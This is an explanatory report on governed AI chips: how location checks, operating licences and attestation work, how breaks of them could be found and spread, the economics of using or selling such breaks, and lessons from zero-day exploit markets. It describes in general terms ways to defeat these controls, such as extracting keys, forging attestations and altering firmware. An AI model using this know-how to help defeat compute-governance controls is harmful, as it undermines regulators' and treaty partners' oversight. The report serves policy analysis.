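# How breaks of secure hardware spread among states and criminals, and what that means for governed AI chips

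## Governed AI chips and what it means to break one

A governed chip is an AI chip with a built-in function that reports, limits or licenses its use on behalf of a regulator or a treaty. Developers train the most capable AI systems on very large numbers of specialised processors, which only a handful of companies can design and make. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas a government can withhold chips because they are physical objects. Export controls already do this at the point of sale. A governed chip would extend control to the years after the sale, when the chip is in someone else's possession.

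Whoever holds the chip there may want to remove the function. A break is a working method of defeating a chip's protection, not a single use of that method. Finding one can be expensive, but the result is knowledge, which the finder can sell, give to an ally, publish or lose to a thief. A chip's controls still restrict nearly everyone if only one laboratory in the world can defeat them, but they may restrict almost no one if that laboratory's method leaks and requires only a downloaded file.

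### What the chip does, and what a break gives the attacker

Reporting location is the simplest of the three functions in the proposals. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its answer with a unique private key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes ten milliseconds, the answer came from at most 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers can narrow the location to a region. An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying the answer, but gains little, since the regulator can assume the worst about any chip whose location is unproven. Making it look closer is harder, though O'Gara and colleagues note that a fast private line could carry the answer more quickly than the regulator expects of ordinary internet traffic.

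A break of the chip itself is much more serious, because an owner who can read out the private key can load the key onto another chip. That second chip can stay in the permitted country and answer every challenge while the original is used somewhere else.

An operating licence limits use directly: it is a signed message that authorises a set quantity of computation. A meter on the chip counts the work, perhaps in clock cycles, and when the allowance runs out the chip slows down or stops until the operator obtains a new licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one scheme in which an expired licence leaves the chip with 1 per cent of its performance. Each licence carries the issuer's signature, a serial number and the chip's identity, so that an operator cannot forge a licence, reuse it or move it to another chip. An attacker who defeats the signature check,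 the meter or the throttle can run the chip indefinitely without permission. Intel already sells processors with features that customers must buy a licence to unlock, but Ansari lists hardware licensing for governance among the mechanisms that still need research.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or state, which a remote party can check. For governance, the useful statements are about the work the chip has done, for example that a training run used less than an agreed amount of computation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which monitors everything that goes in and out and signs such statements without revealing the details of the model. Two rival states could then check an agreement without inspecting each other's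 laboratories. But a state that could break this hardware could train a model it had promised not to train and still provide a validly signed statement that it had complied. The other state might well end up worse off than with no verification if it had held back its own work in return.

### The parts that a break has to defeat

The same few parts support all three functions. When a chip powers up, it first runs its boot ROM, code that the factory fixes permanently. The boot ROM checks the digital signature on the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, and loads the firmware only if the manufacturer signed it. The firmware can then answer location challenges, check licences and read the meter. An attestation key, also installed at the factory, lets the chip sign its reports.

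Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) widely used for AI, already has much of this. Ansari describes its signed firmware, remote attestation and keys fused into the chip at manufacture. Nvidia built these features for cloud computing, where several customers share hardware. Ansari quotes a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

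### Finding a break and using it

Breaking governed AI chips involves a one-time identification cost, for finding and proving a break, and an exploitation cost, for applying the known break to each further chip. Suppose, with invented figures, that a smuggling network buys a method for $20 million and uses it on 50,000 chips, which comes to $400 per chip. If the method is pure software, that is nearly the total cost. If each chip also needs $2,000 of physical work, the network pays another $100 million, and the total rises to $2,400 per chip.

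More generally, for an identification cost *I*, an exploitation cost *e* and *n* chips, the cost per chip is *I*/*n* + *e*. The two terms are equal when *n* = *I*/*e*, which in the example is 10,000 chips. An attacker with fewer chips spends more on identification than on exploitation, and one with more chips spends more on exploitation. A second party that copies the break for free pays only *e*, which is almost nothing for the software method but still 2,000 dollars a chip for the physical one. Leaks and thefts of a break therefore do far more damage when exploitation is cheap.

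At 2,400 dollars a chip, the break would add only 5 to 7 per cent to the price of a smuggled chip, which may be too little to deter smuggling. This is based on the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page in favour of location checks, which estimates that 140,000 chips worth 5 to 7 billion dollars were smuggled to China in 2024, or roughly 36,000 to 50,000 dollars each. Estimates of the number of chips vary widely. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI of about two million over 2024 and 2025, while Nvidia has described the diversion uncovered by the authorities and the press as insignificant. If one method worked on two million chips, its price of 20 million dollars would add 10 dollars a chip, and the physical work would cost 4 billion dollars in total.

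### Four kinds of break

How easily a break spreads depends on what it defeats. Every chip with the same design or software version shares the same flaws in logic or firmware, such as a licence check that accepts something it should refuse. An attacker can pass on a break that uses such a flaw as a file or a description, and it costs almost nothing to apply. Manufacturers can fix firmware flaws by issuing a new version. Petrie and colleagues would also have the chip stop working unless its owner installs an update regularly, for instance every three months. That would shorten the life of many breaks, though not of one that also disables the update requirement. A flaw in the boot ROM usually lasts as long as the chip, because updates can't change the code.

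Server processors give some idea of how often such flaws turn up. Intel designed SGX to shield a program from the rest of the machine it runs on, but researchers defeated it repeatedly, with attacks that include Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. Ansari calls this history cautionary. SGX runs on general-purpose processors, so its particular flaws do not carry over to AI chips, but AI chips share the difficulty of keeping a secret inside a machine that somebody else controls.

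A secret shared by many chips is even more dangerous. Extracting it from one chip may take an expensive laboratory, but the result is a short string of digits that unlocks all the others. The licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe avoids this by giving each chip only the issuer's public key, which can be used to check licences but not to create them. The danger is then that a thief could steal the issuer's private key, which is not stored on any chip, and use it to license any chip in the scheme. One design that Ansari describes hardwires the public key into the silicon, so the issuer could not easily make existing chips reject the thief's licences.

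If each chip has its own secret key, a thief who extracts one key can impersonate only that chip, and the regulator can remove that chip's identity from its list once it learns of the theft. A stolen key is therefore hardly worth sharing. The extraction method may be worth sharing, but the next person to use it has to repeat it on every chip he wants to disguise.

The last kind of break is a physical procedure that the attacker repeats on every chip, for instance opening the package and altering the circuit with a focused beam of ions. The instructions are easy to share, but following them takes a laboratory and trained staff, which are harder to acquire. Ansari concludes that such attacks do not scale, and finds it economically implausible that even a highly capable attacker would edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. Whether that holds depends on the cost per chip. Ansari is surely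 right if it is 100,000 dollars, but probably wrong if it is 2,000 dollars, as in the example. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and ion-beam machines are getting cheaper, and they cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. The case shows that manual work on costly processors can become routine in a factory, though it is only a partial guide because those workers did not need to defeat a protection inside the chip.

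An attacker does not always need to compromise thousands of chips. Some proposals would cap the number of chips an operator may link for training. O'Gara and colleagues observe that, under such a cap, a few compromised devices could connect nominally separate clusters, which would make even an expensive physical procedure worthwhile.

### Who attacks, and whose chip

Ansari sorts attackers into three classes by what they can do. Smugglers and commercial firms mostly look for logical weaknesses: firmware that the chip fails to check properly, or errors in the way it validates a licence. Well-funded private groups in permissive countries can add some physical attacks on selected chips, such as inferring a key from the chip's power consumption or disturbing its voltage so that a check fails. States have semiconductor laboratories and can take a chip apart layer by layer. They may also get at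 the supply chain and plant a weakness before the chips leave the factory, which Ansari considers the more serious threat because it affects a whole production run at once. (Other work on governed chips also classes attackers by how much they fear discovery.)

These classes describe what each attacker can find on his own. A smuggler who obtains a state's firmware exploit can defeat that chip design as well as the state can. If he obtains the state's ion-beam procedure instead, he still lacks the laboratory needed to carry it out. Under Ansari's standard of protection, breaking a chip should cost firms and private groups more than complying would, and tampering by a state should leave evidence that inspectors can find. The first requirement assumes that firms and private groups do not obtain a state's methods.

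Whether the attacker owns the chip also matters. O'Gara and colleagues explain that designers of chip security have historically tried to protect the user's secrets from outsiders, whereas a governed chip has to resist its own user. An owner can open the case, ruin a few samples and take months. An outsider who wants to steal a model from someone else's data centre usually has to work remotely and unnoticed. Some phone owners unlock their own phones, while intelligence agencies break into other people's, and a method that works for one purpose may be useless for the other.

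Governed chips would give outsiders another target, because a function that can stop a chip can also be used for sabotage. Petrie and colleagues would therefore keep the circuit that responds to tampering separate from the processor that communicates with the outside world, so that nobody can trigger the circuit remotely.

### The position in December 2026

In the United States, the Chip Security Act would make some form of location check a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Representatives Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Bill Huizenga, a Republican, sponsor it in the House. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported in early December 2026 that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval the Act needed to be included in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet released the bill's final text or passed it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the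 Act looked likely to become law.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether an exported chip has been illegally diverted. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic on-site audits, and the department would choose among them. If it chose only audits, the chip would contain no new function to break.

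The Act concerns chips' location and does not require disabling them. An earlier text of the bill, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes, rules out reading it as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing blocks a chip's use outside a permitted area). A smuggler who does not care whether the regulator notices his chip is missing can therefore ignore the challenges and keep computing. He needs a break only to hide the diversion, which matters if he wants to keep buying from the same supplier.

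Nvidia has meanwhile taken some steps on its own. Eastland reports that Nvidia will require specialist cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. An earlier report, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, described the location feature as an optional update that would use the chip's confidential-computing functions, the same family of protections as the H100's attestation.

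The Argentine news site Infobae reported in November 2026 that Foster would go beyond location checks with a stricter proposal the following year. It would require operators of advanced processors to hold a licence, which each chip would have to verify before going online. Tech.co's *New Bipartisan Bill Takes Aim at Nvidia Chip Smuggling* described his original plan of 2025 as one that would also stop unlicensed chips from booting. Ansari cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop fully, and that it would take another four years before enough chips in use had them. A smuggled chip computes as well as any other under the Chip Security Act, but under a licensing law it would be of little use unless someone broke its licence check.

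## Why the holder of a break keeps it, uses it or passes it on

A break is information, so its holder can give away a copy and still have it. Economists call such goods non-rivalrous, and *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) applies the term to software vulnerabilities. Passing on a copy can still make the break less useful to the holder. A manufacturer that learns of the break may fix the flaw, and a regulator that learns of it may stop trusting reports from the affected chips. If a rival state learns of it, the break works as well as before, but the holder loses his advantage over that rival. Even if he shares it with no one, someone else may find the same flaw independently.

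The holder has five options, and he can combine several of them.

| Option | Gain | Risk of exposure | Loss of exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it unused | The chance to use it later | Low, apart from theft and leaks | None, unless someone else finds it |
| Use it | Unrestricted computation, or access to someone else's chips | Depends on who can examine the chips | None while nobody notices |
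| Sell it | The price | Higher, since a buyer may be careless or resell it | At least one other party has it, even after an exclusive sale |
| Share it with an ally | Intelligence or favours in return | Higher, though the ally also wants it kept secret | Limited to the ally if the secret holds |
| Publish it | Reputation, a reward, or a fix for the holder's own chips | Certain | Complete |

The best choice depends on who holds the break. A researcher without a data centre gains nothing by running AI chips past their limits, so he will probably sell the break or publish it. A state that has promised to limit its training runs can gain a lot by using a break. But a state that relies on the same chips to check a rival's promises also has a reason to get the flaw fixed.

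### When to use it

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model the choice between using an exploit now and saving it. The holder knows what is at stake this year, but for later years he knows only how likely each level of stakes is. If he uses the exploit, the target may notice and close the hole. If he waits, someone may close it anyway. The model has four quantities besides the current stake *s*:

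- *P*, persistence, is the chance that an unused exploit still works next year.
- *S*, stealth, is the chance that it still works next year if he uses it now.
- *w*, the discount factor, is what a gain next year is worth today. At 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now.
- *V* is the value of holding the exploit before the year's stake is known.

Using the exploit brings in *s* now and leaves an expected future value of *wSV*. Waiting brings in nothing now and leaves *wPV*. The holder should therefore use it when *s* + *wSV* is greater than *wPV*, which gives the rule

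*s* > *wV*(*P* − *S*).

The right-hand side is the future value that he puts at risk by using the exploit this year.

Suppose that the roll of a die sets the stake each year, that *P* is 0.8 and *S* is 0.4, and that *w* is 0.9. The holder tries a policy of using the exploit on a 3 or higher. He then uses it in two years out of three and gains 4.5 on average each time, so

*V* = ⅔ × (4.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 × *V*) + ⅓ × (0.9 × 0.8 × *V*) = 3 + 0.48*V*,

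and *V* is 5.77. The rule puts the threshold at 0.9 × 5.77 × 0.4, or about 2.1. He should use the exploit on a 3 and wait on a 2, which agrees with the policy he tried. Every other policy gives a lower *V*.

Rare but very large stakes make waiting more attractive. If the six faces of the die stand for stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the threshold rises to 7.3 and the holder uses the exploit in only half of the years. If the stake is the same every year, the holder gains nothing by waiting. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who use stolen credit card data. These criminals do best to use an exploit as soon as they can and for as long as they can.

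Axelrod and Iliev also apply their model to real cases. The Stuxnet computer worm disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. It relied on four zero-days, so its persistence was probably low, but it was hidden well enough to avoid detection for 17 months. The stakes were high, and the attackers apparently used it as soon as they could. China's halt of rare-earth exports in 2010, during a dispute with Japan over a detained trawler captain, involved no computers but posed the same choice of when to act. China controlled 97 per cent of world exports and could probably have held the threat in reserve for years. The halt got the captain released within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev think China would have done better to wait for a more important dispute.

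A critic at the University of Kent objected that users of the model must guess the probabilities and put a number on gains that nobody can measure. This objection applies fairly to any exact threshold, including the ones above. The model is more useful for comparing situations in which *P* and *S* are clearly close together or clearly far apart.

### Breaking one's own chips

An attack on someone else's computer can leave traces that the victim may find. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for zero-day attacks. If such attacks end at a steady rate, only about 31 per cent would last a year, so *S* would be far below *P*.

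When an owner breaks his own governed chips, nobody else sees the extra computation if his data centre is closed to outsiders and the chips do not report. Using the break then hardly changes the chance that it is discovered, so *S* is close to *P* and the threshold is close to zero. In the die example, with *S* and *P* both at 0.8, he should use the break every year, and *V* rises from 5.77 to 12.5. He has no reason to save it for a crisis, because using it today does not make it less likely to work then.

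This holds only for secret use. A state that openly stripped the controls from all its chips at once would be closer to China's position in 2010. Other countries would notice immediately and respond, so *S* would be low, and the state would do better to wait until the stakes were very high.

Regular reporting lowers *S* if the reports can expose the owner. If a break only stops the chip from reporting, the regulator will notice the missing reports. An owner who can forge reports is safer, but a forged report may still conflict with other evidence, such as the site's electricity use. If each monthly report has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing him, he has a 54 per cent chance of getting through a year of reports, and *S* falls from 0.8 to 0.43. The chances are probably not independent, however, because a forgery that passes in January will usually pass in February unless the regulator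 changes the check.

Inspection has a similar effect. If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance each year of discovering the break and can then disable it, *S* falls to 0.4. This matches the original die example, in which the holder still uses the break in two years out of three. The risk of losing a break only weakly deters the holder from using it, because he gains nothing from a break he never uses.

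A penalty deters the owner much more. Suppose he also loses 10, on the scale of the die, when the break is discovered, because the regulator seizes his chips or a rival abandons the agreement. (The published model doesn't include this penalty, though Axelrod and Iliev say that the gain from use should take such losses into account.) Since he expects to lose 5 each time he uses the break, only a 6 is worth the risk, and *V* drops from 5.77 to about 0.5.

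How well inspection works also depends on the kind of break. Opening a chip's package may leave permanent, visible damage, but an owner might remove altered software before the inspectors arrive. Software can also delete itself, as Stuxnet did after completing its task.

Compulsory updates, which Petrie and colleagues propose, lower the value of a break without delaying its use. An update can close the hole whether or not the holder has exploited it, so *P* and *S* fall together. If both fall to 0.4, *V* falls from 12.5 to about 5.5, but the threshold stays at zero, so the holder still does best to use the break at once.

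The same arithmetic gives a minimum price for selling the break. Suppose a sale would lower both *P* and *S* from 0.8 to 0.6, because the buyer might expose the break. *V* would fall from 12.5 to 7.6, so the owner should refuse any offer below 4.9. He should ask for more if the buyer is a competitor. A finder who cannot use the break himself would not lose this value, so he can accept much less.

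### How long exploits stay secret

The best evidence on how long breaks stay secret comes from software. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for RAND, used data on 207 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. A private group had developed them, and according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, its members were active in the grey and white markets, where governments and manufacturers buy. More than half of the underlying vulnerabilities had not become public by March 2016.

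Ablon and Bogart estimate from these data that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average after its discovery. A quarter last no more than about a year and a half, and another quarter last more than nine and a half years. They found no feature of a vulnerability that reliably predicted a long or short life, though they caution that the sample may have been too small to show one. If exploits are lost at a steady rate, an average of 6.9 years means that about 87 per cent survive any given year.

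Exploits that the group had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. This may be because more people already knew about them, or because outsiders tend to sell vulnerabilities that are easier to find.

Ablon and Bogart also measured rediscovery, which is when a second party independently finds the same vulnerability. In a typical 90-day period, outsiders found and disclosed 0.87 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the group's stock. The figure was 5.76 per cent for a typical year and 40 per cent for the full 14 years.

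Herr and colleagues used a different method and found higher rates. They collected 2,679 records of mostly serious vulnerabilities in four open-source projects and found that at least two separate parties had reported 340 of them, or 12.7 per cent. The rate was 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser, 14.0 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for the Android phone system. The rate for OpenSSL, an encryption library, was 3.5 per cent, but this was based on only 57 records.

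These are corrected figures. The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* had reported 15 to 20 per cent, from the first version of the paper. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, then acknowledged two mistakes. The revised paper removed, among other things, duplicates generated by Google's testing software.

### Why the estimates differ

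Even after the correction, the gap is large. The rediscovery rate within three months of the first report was 9.5 per cent for Chrome and 20.2 per cent for Android, compared with RAND's 0.87 per cent over 90 days.

Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counted. Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that one group had kept secret and checked which ones the public later found. Herr and colleagues started with flaws that someone had already reported, so every flaw in their sample was one that people could find at the time. Different searchers often use the same automated tools, which tend to lead them to the same flaws. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

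The flaws also differed. The private group wanted exploits that worked, while the public records include some flaws that may be impossible to exploit. About 60 per cent of the flaws in RAND's sample were in closed-source products, mostly Microsoft's. Rediscovery seems to vary with severity too. Herr and colleagues quote figures from Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, showing rediscovery rates of 16.9 per cent for the most severe flaws and 28.1 per cent for the next tier.

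Counting reports probably misses many rediscoveries. Few people report a flaw after the developer has fixed it, and criminals have little reason to report one at all. Two parties found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. The count also includes some false rediscoveries, because some people submit the same flaw under several names to collect more rewards.

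RAND's sample is the better guide to a state that holds a secret break, because it consists of working exploits that their finders kept to themselves. But the sample is small, and other researchers cannot check it because the data are private. Herr and colleagues decline to apply their own rates to an intelligence agency's stock of vulnerabilities. They mention that someone else had already discovered one of five serious vulnerabilities in a leak of tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA), but five cases are too few to give a rate.

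For the owner of a closed data centre, the dispute over rediscovery rates affects the value of a break more than when to use it. If rediscovery were the only danger, *P* would be 0.94 at RAND's annual rate and 0.78 at the Android rate. With *S* equal to *P* and the stakes of the die, *V* would be 22.7 at RAND's rate and 11.7 at the Android rate. In both cases, the owner should use the break immediately.

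### Why hardware may be different

Anyone with an ordinary computer can search Chrome for flaws, but searching an AI chip for physical weaknesses takes a laboratory and several expendable chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. With fewer people looking, rediscovery should be slower than in either study.

One reason to doubt this, however, is that people can study an AI chip's firmware with much cheaper equipment if they can get a copy. In one case in the Android data, the researcher Gal Beniamini and Qualcomm's staff independently found the same flaw in the protected area of Qualcomm's phone processors, which is meant to stay secure even if the rest of the phone is compromised. The flaw let Beniamini run his own code there. Smugglers and states would also have a new reason to search for breaks in governed chips, and only a few designs to search. Axelrod and Iliev expect more searching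 to lower persistence, which would make holders use their breaks sooner.

Rediscovery of a flaw that the manufacturer cannot fix ends the holder's exclusivity, but the break keeps working. Ablon and Bogart call a vulnerability "immortal" if it is in a product whose maker no longer issues updates. A flaw in a chip's boot ROM is usually just as lasting.

The regulator could still respond in other ways, such as rejecting attestations from that chip design or sending inspectors. This would hurt an owner who needs the regulator's approval to buy more chips or to show that he is complying with a treaty. A smuggler without that need could keep using the break until his chips wear out.

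## How exploits are bought, sold and resold

The best public record of exploit sales comes from emails leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. Tsyrklevich used them in *Hacking Team* (2015) to reconstruct how the company bought zero-days from freelancers and brokers. The exploits were for ordinary software such as web browsers and Adobe's Flash player, but anyone selling a break of a governed chip would face many of the same problems.

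### A sale from start to finish

In October 2013 a Russian freelancer, Vitaliy Toropov, offered Hacking Team several exploits for browser components. The company chose one for Flash and had three days to test it. It then paid $20,000, followed by $15,000 a month later and $10,000 the month after that. If Adobe had fixed the flaw, the remaining payments would have stopped. The sale was non-exclusive, so Toropov could sell the same exploit to others.

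The buyer and seller have to agree beforehand exactly what the exploit works against. Hacking Team once bought an Adobe Reader exploit through the broker Netragard and found that it failed on one version of Windows. Netragard replied that the specification had never included that version, and the developer asked for another $30,000 to support it. A seller may also promise a replacement if the flaw is fixed. Adobe fixed the flaw behind Toropov's third exploit within a month of the sale, and he supplied another for free.

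Some contracts include support because an unrelated update can stop an exploit from working. The Russian broker Operation Zero offered such terms to Peter Williams, an executive at the US contractor Trenchant who was secretly selling the broker tools stolen from his employer. According to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer*, one contract paid him $10,000 a month for at least three months of support. Another paid 60 per cent of the price at the start and 20 per cent in each of two later payments, the same split Hacking Team had used for Toropov's third exploit ten years earlier.

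Many finders sell through a broker, who knows the buyers and takes a commission. Brokers quoted in *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned compilation that contains some errors, put their share at 15 to 17 per cent. A broker's business depends on keeping buyers and sellers from dealing directly. The broker Netragard's contract barred customers from recruiting its developers until a year after the contract ended, and allowed Netragard to keep the developers' identities secret. Hacking Team thought brokers simply passed on higher costs, so in 2014 it went to a security conference in Singapore to recruit researchers directly. One of them founded a company and worked for Hacking Team for a yearly fee.

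The end customer is usually a police force or an intelligence agency, which may buy the exploit itself or spyware that has the exploit built in.

### Proving that the exploit works

A buyer cannot judge an exploit without seeing it, but once he has seen it he may no longer need to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. Even a description of the exploit can reveal too much. Tsyrklevich points out that some entries in one broker's catalogue were for flaws in programs so small that an expert could search for the flaw himself. A boot ROM is also small compared with a browser, so advertising a flaw in a particular chip's boot ROM would show rivals and the manufacturer where to look.

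Hacking Team usually received the exploit before it paid. It offered to fly Toropov to Milan for the first test, but he trusted the company and let it test without him. His risk was limited because Hacking Team needed more exploits and had few reliable suppliers, so it had good reason not to cheat him. Toropov also had a reputation from reporting dozens of flaws to public reward programmes since 2011. Hacking Team was less careful with another seller, whose credentials were doubtful, and apparently bought a fake exploit for Microsoft Office.

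Buyers and sellers who do not trust each other can use escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the exploit passes a test. But if the buyer runs the test, he can falsely report a failure and keep a copy. The third party could run the test instead, but would then have a copy. None of the Hacking Team deals that Tsyrklevich describes used escrow.

Instalments protect the buyer if the flaw is fixed early. They also give the seller a reason to be discreet. After the first payment, Toropov was still owed $25,000, which he would have lost if careless resale had alerted Adobe to the flaw. This incentive lasted two months. The seller, in turn, has to trust the buyer to keep paying. Williams's contracts promised him more than $4 million, but the court documents confirm only that he received more than $1.3 million upfront.

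A chip break can be easier to prove without giving it away. The buyer can send the seller a locked chip and get it back unlocked. If the seller claims to have a signing key, the buyer can choose a random message, ask him to sign it, and check the signature with the public key. A valid signature proves that the seller has the key without revealing it.

### Brokers and their customers

Exploit sellers treated Hacking Team as a second-rate customer. Many dealt only with governments, and the French firm VUPEN told Hacking Team that it reserved iPhone exploits for certain clients. Thomas Lim, founder of the Singaporean firm COSEINC, insisted on meeting in a third country and then offered three exploits, two of them for flaws the manufacturers had already fixed.

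Zerodium, which Chaouki Bekrar founded in 2015, made part of this trade public by posting price lists. It resold the exploits it bought to a small number of clients, mostly intelligence and police agencies in NATO countries. The news site ForkLog attributes Zerodium's decline by the mid-2020s to richer competitors, notably Crowdfense in the United Arab Emirates, and to faster updates from Apple and Google, which shortened the time exploits kept working.

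Operation Zero, founded in St Petersburg in 2021, says it sells only to customers outside NATO. SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* reports that it claims to work with private and government organisations in Russia. China once had open programmes of this kind, but TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* finds that regulatory changes have hidden most of them from public view. Lawfare describes China's hacking contests as completely co-opted by the state.

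Government contractors such as Trenchant develop exploits themselves and sell them only to the United States and its allies. This avoids brokers, but an employee can still take the tools to one, as the Williams case shows. Spyware firms sell to a much wider group. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools or services.

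Almost anyone can advertise on criminal forums, so an anonymous listing does not show that the exploit works or that anyone has paid the asking price. Forums are also unstable marketplaces. After police disrupted the forum XSS in July 2025, ZeroFox expected the forum's users to move to rivals such as Exploit or RAMP, which is particularly strict about whom it admits (*Major Cybercrime Forum Disrupted by Law Enforcement*, 2025). If someone offers a governed-chip break on such a forum, regulators should treat the offer as a reason to investigate, not yet as evidence that the chip is broken.

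### Exclusivity and second-hand copies

Toropov charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale as for a non-exclusive one, which suggests that he expected to sell most exploits several times. Another broker, Vulnerabilities Brokerage International, asked $105,000 for exclusive rights to a Firefox exploit and $84,000 for non-exclusive rights. At those prices, two non-exclusive sales would bring in 60 per cent more than one exclusive sale. A dishonest seller could earn even more by charging the exclusive price and then secretly selling another copy.

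The first buyer would struggle to catch a seller who broke a promise not to resell an exploit. If the exploit turns up elsewhere, the seller may have resold it, but someone may also have stolen it or another researcher may have found the same flaw. Suing the seller would mean discussing an exploit that the buyer wants to keep secret.

Customers can also resell the exploits they buy. Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, which suggests that Operation Zero or one of its customers had passed it on. He later sold Operation Zero at least one more tool.

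Customers who buy an exploit non-exclusively also share the risk of discovery. Kaspersky, a security company, once published a report on code that it attributed to Hacking Team, but the code came with VUPEN's exploits, and several of VUPEN's customers were using it.

An exploit still has some value after the manufacturer fixes the flaw, because many users are slow to update. Most of what Hacking Team bought from VUPEN came from its archive of exploits for older flaws. Attackers can also start using a flaw after the fix comes out. The maker of Ivanti Connect Secure, a product that companies use for remote access, fixed a serious flaw in February 2025, and TrendAI reports that a hacking group began exploiting it about a month later. An exploit can therefore pass from agencies that pay for secrecy to poorer buyers who only need to find a machine without the fix.

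This second-hand market could be much larger for governed chips. Phone owners want security fixes, but a chip owner who wants to break the controls will refuse the update, so an optional update protects almost none of the chips most likely to be attacked. A compulsory update could end most of the trade in old firmware exploits. If the flaw is in the boot ROM, which updates can't change, old copies of the exploit would work as well as new ones, and the price would fall mainly because more people had them.

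### Selling a break of a governed chip

The likely buyers want different things. A smuggler needs a cheap method that works on many chips and has little reason to pay for exclusivity. A data-centre operator who still has to report to a regulator needs his forged reports to stay convincing, so he would value support from the seller. A government would probably pay the most for exclusivity, since each additional user makes the regulator more likely to learn of the break.

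How far the seller can prevent copying depends on what he sells. If he has stolen the private key that a regulator uses to issue licences, he would do better to keep it and sell individual licences, because anyone who bought the key could compete with him. In Ansari's scheme, customers could not reuse or transfer the licences, so he could keep selling new ones without competition from resale, at least until the regulator noticed licences that it had never issued.

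Modified firmware is much harder to control. A buyer can copy the file to every chip of the same design and give it to anyone. The seller could add a check that ties each copy to one chip, but the buyer owns the chip and can try to remove that check, as the seller did with the regulator's check.

A seller can hide the method inside a device that counts each use. As a precedent from phone unlocking, *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* reports that in 2018 Grayshift sold police forces a device limited to 300 unlocks and to a permitted area, and charged twice as much for one with unlimited unlocks. A state with a good laboratory might still take such a device apart and recover the method.

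The seller has the most control if he never lets the method leave his workshop. Cellebrite, another phone-unlocking company, had police send in the phones they wanted unlocked and charged for each one. Someone who breaks governed chips could do the same, and for a physical break this may be the only practical arrangement, since most customers would have no laboratory. If he earned $1,000 a chip after costs, he would need to treat 20,000 chips to match the $20 million that the smuggling network in the earlier example paid for the method outright. Customers would have to trust him with processors worth tens of thousands of dollars each, and the police could raid the workshop. With a software break, a customer might also read the altered firmware out of a returned chip and copy it.

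If updates were compulsory, customers might need a new version of the break after each one. The seller could then charge a subscription and cut off anyone he caught reselling. Frequent updates would make breaks more expensive to use, but they might also make it easier for sellers to prevent resale.

### Attempts to restrain the trade

On 24 February 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies. The Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network* (2026) says that the firm bought at least eight stolen tools made for the US government and its allies, and resold them to at least one unauthorised user. According to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*, the sanctions freeze any property that those named hold within US jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans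 to deal with them. The State Department also used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act for the first time.

A Russian broker that avoids NATO customers and pays in cryptocurrency may have little property for the United States to freeze. Its associates can also start new companies easily. The two sanctioned firms with addresses in Dubai date from December 2024 and 2025, according to OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026), the Treasury's official list. The sanctions will probably do more to deter researchers in the United States, who now risk penalties for selling to Operation Zero even if they found the exploit themselves.

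In February 2024 Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process, which brings together governments, companies and campaigners to limit the spread and misuse of commercial hacking tools. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) asks governments to license exports only for a specific user and a lawful purpose, to consider excluding irresponsible suppliers from public contracts, and to explore requiring suppliers to know their customers. It also covers the risk that government hackers will misuse their skills after leaving their jobs. Williams, who once worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, is an example.

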